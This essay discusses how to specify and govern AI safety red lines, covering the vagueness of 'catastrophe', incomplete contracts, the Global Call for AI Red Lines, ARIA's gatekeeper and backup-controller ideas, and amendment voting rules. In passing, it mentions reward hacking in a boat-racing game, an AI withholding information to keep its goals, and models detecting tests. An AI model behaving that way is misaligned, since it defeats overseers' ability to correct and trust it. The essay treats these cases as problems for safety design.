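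The paper proposes the ratio *I(O; I)/H(O)* as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning a better aligned system. This measure can be badly misleading. A specification that labels every harmful outcome harmless, and every harmless one harmful, gets a perfect score of 1, because a reader who knew the labels were swapped could recover the right ones. A specification that forbids everything scores 0, although an AI that obeyed it would never act and so would never do harm by acting. Safety depends on which way the specification errs. If the outcome set *C* contains every truly harmful outcome and some harmless ones, a proof that *C* is improbable also shows that harm is improbable.

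Part of Young's argument still holds, because the hospital's list was finite and known, whereas nobody has a list of everything an AI might do to the world. Nor can anyone copy a judgement that people haven't made yet. In Young's example, an AI must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Even a perfect forecast of the medical results wouldn't settle which choice minimises harm. People disagree about that, so an engineer has no single *O* to copy.

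### Where a heap stops being a heap

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) starts from the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. "Catastrophe" has the same problem. If 1,000 deaths are a catastrophe, then surely 999 are too, and so on down to one.

Philosophers have offered three main explanations, and Dobbe and colleagues connect each with an approach to AI safety:

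- **The boundary exists but people don't know where it is.** Engineers who think this way try to learn it by observing what people choose.
- **Nothing in the world favours one boundary over another.** People who hold this view about values often want the right to refuse a system altogether.
- **The boundary is wherever a community puts it.** Persians and Romans could each have had their own definition of a heap. Researchers on algorithmic fairness similarly work with many definitions of fairness.

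Dobbe and colleagues find all three approaches incomplete. Some preferences are hard to observe, and others can be observed only through surveillance. Refusing a bad system doesn't show how to build a better one. Having several fairness definitions to choose from doesn't settle who gets to choose. They conclude that mathematics alone can't settle what "safe" means, and that the people affected have to deliberate about it. They treat dissent as useful feedback, because an objection may show that a specification needs amending.

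No formula can determine exactly which harms count as an AI catastrophe, but people can still choose a threshold, as many countries did when they set the age of adulthood at 18. The vagueness affects only cases near the threshold. People can argue about whether 40 deaths are a catastrophe, but human extinction would be one on anyone's definition.

A harder problem is what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls parity. Two options are on a par when they matter about equally but are so different in kind that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. Preventing a rigged election and preventing 100 deaths might be on a par. If so, a committee could agree on every fact and definition, and there would still be no correct answer about which deserves the stricter limit. Dobbe and colleagues add that the decision is political, because some people with a stake in it have more power than others.

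### Peas, hurricanes and gaps left on purpose

Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would determine what each party must do in every situation, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can rarely write one. For example, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. The goals that engineers give to AI systems have similar gaps. When OpenAI rewarded an AI for scoring points in a boat-racing game, the AI learned to circle the targets for points without finishing the race.

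Some gaps arise because the drafters didn't think of a case, or because covering it would cost too much. Others are deliberate. The parties may expect to know more later, and plan to renegotiate or let a judge decide. A party may also notice a missing case and keep quiet, because mentioning it would weaken its position. An AI developer that has seen its model do something alarming has the same reason to keep quiet if the draft specification doesn't cover that behavior.

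Contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill in what is missing. A contract for peas, for example, doesn't have to say that rotten ones don't count. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI that can draw on this background of law and culture as people do. That might well make AI behave better, but a verifier can't check a requirement that is missing from the written specification.

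The comparison with contracts also suggests that a specification can leave gaps for harms that people can repair, but needs clauses for irreversible harms in advance, even crude ones. A judge can rule on the peas after the hurricane and award damages. No court can do that after an extinction, and damages wouldn't restore a democracy that a permanent dictatorship had replaced.

### A short list, accepted for different reasons

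People can agree on what would be intolerable without sharing a view of the good life. A pacifist, a general and an insurer could all forbid an AI to launch nuclear weapons, the pacifist because killing is wrong, the general to keep command, and the insurer because nobody could cover the losses. The philosopher John Rawls called a deeper form of such agreement an "overlapping consensus". Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the 1940s, reported that people with violently opposed ideologies could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

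The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run, relies on this idea. It describes red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree, since even rivals want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders. The United States and China did agree in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The campaign also reports that the same six dangers came up at every workshop it held in its first months:

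- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

The workshops are only modest evidence of a shared minimum, because the people who came had chosen to discuss red lines, and they agreed on headings but not on definitions. The campaign doesn't endorse any specific line and leaves the wording to scientists and diplomats. Discrimination isn't among the six, so people who regard it as the catastrophe would have to accept a minimum that leaves it out.

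People who agree to the same wording for different reasons can also disagree about how it applies to a new case. Suppose engineers propose an AI that would launch missiles only after an enemy had killed everyone in the chain of command. The general might see this as carrying out orders given in advance, while the pacifist would see it as exactly what the rule was meant to prevent.

### Asking for less than a definition of harm

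Critics of guaranteed safe AI have argued that nobody can write a good enough safety specification for an open world. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, has replied that engineers don't need a full account of human values. They only have to describe which states a particular system must stay out of, and they can err on the side of caution. For instance, they may be able to show that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can let it into a human cell. This test is cautious because it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

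Ammann also suggests proving only that the AI never leaves the states from which a simple, trusted backup controller could recover, which is easier than proving safety. Suppose the backup on a power grid can restore the frequency from 49.3 hertz but not from anything lower. The system checks a couple of steps ahead and hands control to the backup if the AI's next moves would take the frequency below 49.3, so nobody has to predict everything the AI might do over the next year.

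The ability to recover is a promising basis for agreement, because people with different goals may all want to be able to reverse course. But somebody still has to define the safe states to which the system should return. Caution also harms some people, such as the patients who needed one of the rejected gene therapies.

Ammann also argues that outsiders can read a written specification and AI tools can search it for surprising consequences, whereas the values a model has learned from feedback are harder to inspect. This openness is useful because it exposes disagreements earlier, but it doesn't settle them.

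Ammann limits the method to fields with solid science behind them, such as power grids and supply chains, and doesn't consider it a promising way to make chatbots safe. Critics are frustrated that supporters stress the dangers of very general AI when explaining why proofs matter, then turn to well-understood, closed systems when explaining why proofs are feasible. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up, for example by making essential infrastructure much harder to attack. If that's right, the work deserves its funding, but it would produce many local specifications rather than one for everybody.

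### How precise can the list become?

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, suggests drawing two boundaries for each red line, one around what is clearly acceptable and one around what is clearly unacceptable. Case studies would gradually narrow the grey area between them. For a certificate, engineers could include the whole grey area in *C*. A system that passed would be safe under every interpretation of the red line, though it might have to give up some harmless behaviour.

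Some red lines are easier to specify in advance than others. "Power-seeking" is hard to define, because an AI that acquires more computing power may only be trying to finish a user's task. The article's tentative definition is an action that gives the system a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future, but downloading a good piece of software might meet that definition. Self-replication looks easier to define, since investigators can check whether a copy exists.

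Even a ban on self-replication loses supporters as its wording becomes more exact. The wordings below are illustrative, though the third is close to one of the campaign's own examples.

| Wording | Who might object |
|---|---|
| AI must not replicate out of control | Hardly anyone |
| AI must not copy itself without explicit human authorisation | Companies whose agents start further copies under a standing permission |
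| Nobody may develop AI capable of copying or significantly improving itself without authorisation | Developers whose models have the ability but have never used it |
| The developer must prove that the yearly chance of this is below 1 in 100,000 | Anyone who thinks no existing test can prove it |
| Foreign inspectors must check the proof | Governments and companies with secrets to protect |

Each added detail gives some government a new reason to withdraw. If 90% of governments could accept each of these five wordings, and their objections were unrelated, about 59% would accept all five. The true figure could be quite different, because the same governments tend to object to several wordings and diplomats can trade concessions.

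Agreement seems most likely to break when a rule forbids something a party wants to do. The American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons was probably easy to accept because neither government wanted to hand the decision to a machine. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a text against using AI for mass surveillance, but it is only a recommendation. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Both subjects are on the campaign's list of lines that could win broad international consensus.

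Scientists have made more progress than governments, though mostly on what to study. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote the new edition of the Singapore Consensus with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of competing American and Chinese companies. They think cooperating on risk thresholds could be in rivals' own interest. They also call human disagreement about how AI should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but note that institutions deal with it in accepted ways, such as voting. In July 2026 they still listed clear, usable red lines for loss of control as a research priority.

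### From Seoul to Paris

Governments first promised shared thresholds for severe AI risks in May 2024, when 27 countries and the EU agreed at a summit in Seoul to develop them, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In their statement, they recognised that an AI could pose such a risk if it meaningfully helped non-state groups to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight. They aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China took part in the discussions but didn't sign the statement.

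The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed a broad statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain, which had signed in Seoul, refused. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little about national security. Companies had promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds. Several published them, but each company chose different wording.

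### The end-of-2026 deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began in September 2025 and asked governments for an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners. The organisers hoped that countries would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them more clearly at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. They hoped a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing countries would then open negotiations by December.

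In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments still had no such agreement, and senior UN officials were still asking for one. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), which would be almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

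US opposition is a large part of why countries have not agreed on red lines for AI. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The campaign for red lines points out that countries adopted the 1997 landmine ban without the largest military powers. That treaty still protected people because each country that joined cleared its own mines. A red line on self-replicating AI would protect people much less if the country with the leading developers stayed outside.

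### Britain's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced another attempt on 30 November 2026. Britain chairs the G20 in 2027 and wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what "we" want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
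- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact does not yet define an outcome set or a probability limit, so a verifier couldn't use it. Much of it covers procedure, which may make it easier to sign, because a government can support incident reports and outside checks without deciding how many deaths make a catastrophe. The first guardrail is more ambitious than it looks, because people disagree about what they want AI to do and the text doesn't define "we".

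The AI Security Institute, a British government body, plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may be more precise. But the institute has also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If the standards set a strict limit, developers might therefore not yet be able to prove that they meet it.

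Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead this effort but needs the United States and China to join. The G20 works by consensus, so either could block the compact or insist on vaguer language. Delay would also affect British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law.

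### ARIA changes its plan

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against a specification and a world model. In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann reports that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

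The change had begun six months earlier for a different reason. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for its tools, but he now thought ordinary models would soon acquire many of the same abilities. ARIA cancelled the competition for that work shortly before applications closed. According to Ammann, the £18 million set aside for it went to the tools themselves.

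The pessimism about consensus deserves some weight because it comes from people who had good reason to hope for consensus. Ammann doesn't explain it in detail, though, and the statement is about timing, so consensus on gatekeepers might still come, but perhaps after the systems they were supposed to control have arrived.

### A fixed core with adjustable limits

Governments could agree in advance on a small core of the specification and on a way to change the rest. The core would name the outcomes that no AI may cause, such as mass death or the permanent loss of human control, and would hardly ever change. An annex, which governments could change fairly easily, would contain the size threshold, the probability limit, the baseline and the approved tests.

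Two of the treaties that the red lines campaign cites as precedents work roughly like this. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons, including ones not yet invented, and keeps separate lists of chemicals for inspectors to monitor. A single negative vote can block an amendment to the treaty, but members can update the lists by a simpler procedure. In 2019, the year after a Novichok attack in the English city of Salisbury, they added Novichok nerve agents. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, members can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a decision that binds everyone. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country has to ratify.

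Members could use the annex to make the core meaningless. If they raised the probability limit to 1, the ban on mass death would stay in the text but every system would pass. The core therefore needs to restrict what the annex can allow. It might, for example, bar members from setting the yearly limit above 1 in 10,000.

Deciding what belongs in the core would be highly contentious. Harms in the annex can be renegotiated at every review, and discrimination and manipulation have been easily dropped from drafts of AI rules since 2023. Civil rights campaigners would therefore have good reason to demand that these harms go in the core, but each addition would make it harder for some government to sign.

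### Who may change it, and how often

AI developers know most about their systems, so they should be able to propose changes to the specification and supply evidence, but giving them votes would let them loosen their own limits. Governments aren't fully neutral voters either, because many of them buy AI for their armed forces or hope to tax its profits. A council could reserve some seats for countries that have no large AI industry but would share the consequences of a disaster.

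Technical experts could update the tests without a political vote, for instance when models become able to detect that they are being tested. Changing the outcome set or the probability limit should require a political vote. A court or panel would have to rule on unclear cases, as judges do for incomplete contracts, and publish each ruling in a form that engineers can add to the formal specification.

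AI systems could also influence how a specification is amended. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an AI which expects people to rewrite its goals may withhold information to keep its present ones. The evidence for an amendment therefore shouldn't come only from the system the amendment would restrict.

More frequent reviews catch new harms sooner but leave engineers less time to produce new proofs. If harms appear at random times and members meet every two years, they consider a new harm a year after it appears, on average. Meeting every six months reduces that delay to three months. But if members tighten a requirement at each of these meetings and a new proof takes four months, operators would lack an up-to-date certificate two-thirds of the time. AI that writes proofs could make those four months much shorter.

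An annual review with an emergency procedure looks like a reasonable compromise. A small committee could tighten a limit at once after an accident, and the change would lapse after six months unless the full council confirmed it.

### Should loosening need more votes?

A limit that is too strict delays benefits, while one that is too loose can allow an irreversible disaster. Loosening a limit also takes regulators less work than tightening it, because proofs that systems meet the stricter limit remain valid. Both are reasons to require a larger majority for loosening. The disadvantage is that a strict limit adopted during a temporary scare can become permanent.

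Suppose nine council members would each allow a different maximum yearly risk: 1 in 100 million, 30 million, 10 million, 3 million, 1 million, 300,000, 100,000, 30,000 and 10,000. Voting by simple majority, they settle on the middle value, 1 in a million. Then an accident makes every member ten times stricter, and a majority tightens the limit to 1 in 10 million. A few years later, the fear has faded and all nine hold their old views again. A simple majority would now return the limit to 1 in a million, but if loosening takes seven votes, the limit stays at 1 in 10 million because only six members want a looser one.

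If loosening a limit takes a larger majority than tightening it, members may refuse to tighten it after an accident because they expect the change to be hard to reverse. A rule meant to protect the public could then leave it with a looser limit. One remedy is to let each tightening expire after a few years unless a majority renews it, but companies could then wait for public attention to move on. It seems best to require the larger majority only for limits on irreversible harms, where a mistaken loosening would be worst, and to use the same majority for tightening and loosening all other limits.

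Members would also need a test for what counts as tightening. A change from *C* and *e* to *C′* and *e′* makes a specification no looser only if

$$C \subseteq C' \quad \text{and} \quad e' \le e$$

A simple majority could pass a change only if the new outcome set included everything in the old one and the new limit was no higher. Any other change would need the larger majority. California's revisions to SB 53 in the summer of 2025, which halved the casualty threshold but loosened most other parts, would have failed this test. To pass the lower threshold by a simple majority, legislators would have had to vote on it separately.

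The formula has a loophole because it leaves out the world model *M*. If members adopt a new model that makes every disaster look ten times less likely, the effect is the same as raising *e* tenfold. People should welcome the new model if it is right, but independent experts ought to check any change of model that would let a rejected system pass.

### Systems that already have approval

When members tighten a limit, they have to decide whether it applies to systems that passed under the old one.

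Suppose ten systems each carry a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and members cut the limit to 1 in 100,000. Over the next five years, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in 200 if the ten keep their old approval throughout, about 1 in 700 if they get a year to comply, and 1 in 2,000 if they comply at once. Most of the benefit of the new limit therefore depends on how long existing systems can run under the old one.

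Switching off all the AI systems at once could itself be dangerous if hospitals or power grids depend on them. Operators could use a trusted backup controller while they wait for a new certificate. Certificates could also be issued with an expiry date. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a fixed period, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. With yearly certificates, a stricter limit would apply to every system within twelve months, and operators would know the renewal date from the start.

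An amendment can't recall copies of a model whose weights (the numbers that make it run) anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that the risks of such a model spread irreversibly after release. It would therefore have to meet both today's limit and the strictest one that members might plausibly want later.

### The argument moves to the amendment rule

One objection is that people who can't agree on a limit won't agree on how to change it either. In the nine-member council, AI companies would lobby for simple majorities and safety groups would insist on seven votes out of nine, because both can predict how each rule would affect decisions. Climate negotiators, for example, still haven't agreed on a voting rule. The amendment rule also needs a rule for its own amendment, which needs another, and so on without end.

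James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic reply in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which is that people who can't agree on a result can often agree on a procedure, because they don't know which side they will be on in future votes. This holds better for governments than for companies, which is another reason to give the votes to governments. A country whose developers lead today may fall behind in five years and want strict limits on everyone else's AI, whereas a company that sells AI can be fairly sure that it will prefer looser limits.

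The endless series of rules is less of a problem in practice, because parliaments and treaty conferences already have procedures that most people accept. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention even accepted a rule that lets one country block an amendment. But most of them were giving up weapons they had little use for, whereas AI is worth a great deal to the countries and companies that lead in it.

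A dispute about the amendment rule is at least narrower, since it concerns a few required majorities and dates, and members wouldn't have to settle it again every time they disagreed about a limit. But delay favors those who want loose limits, because developers mostly choose their own limits on catastrophic risk when there is no international specification. A national law that barred the release of the most dangerous models until governments had agreed would instead give those who want loose limits a reason to settle.
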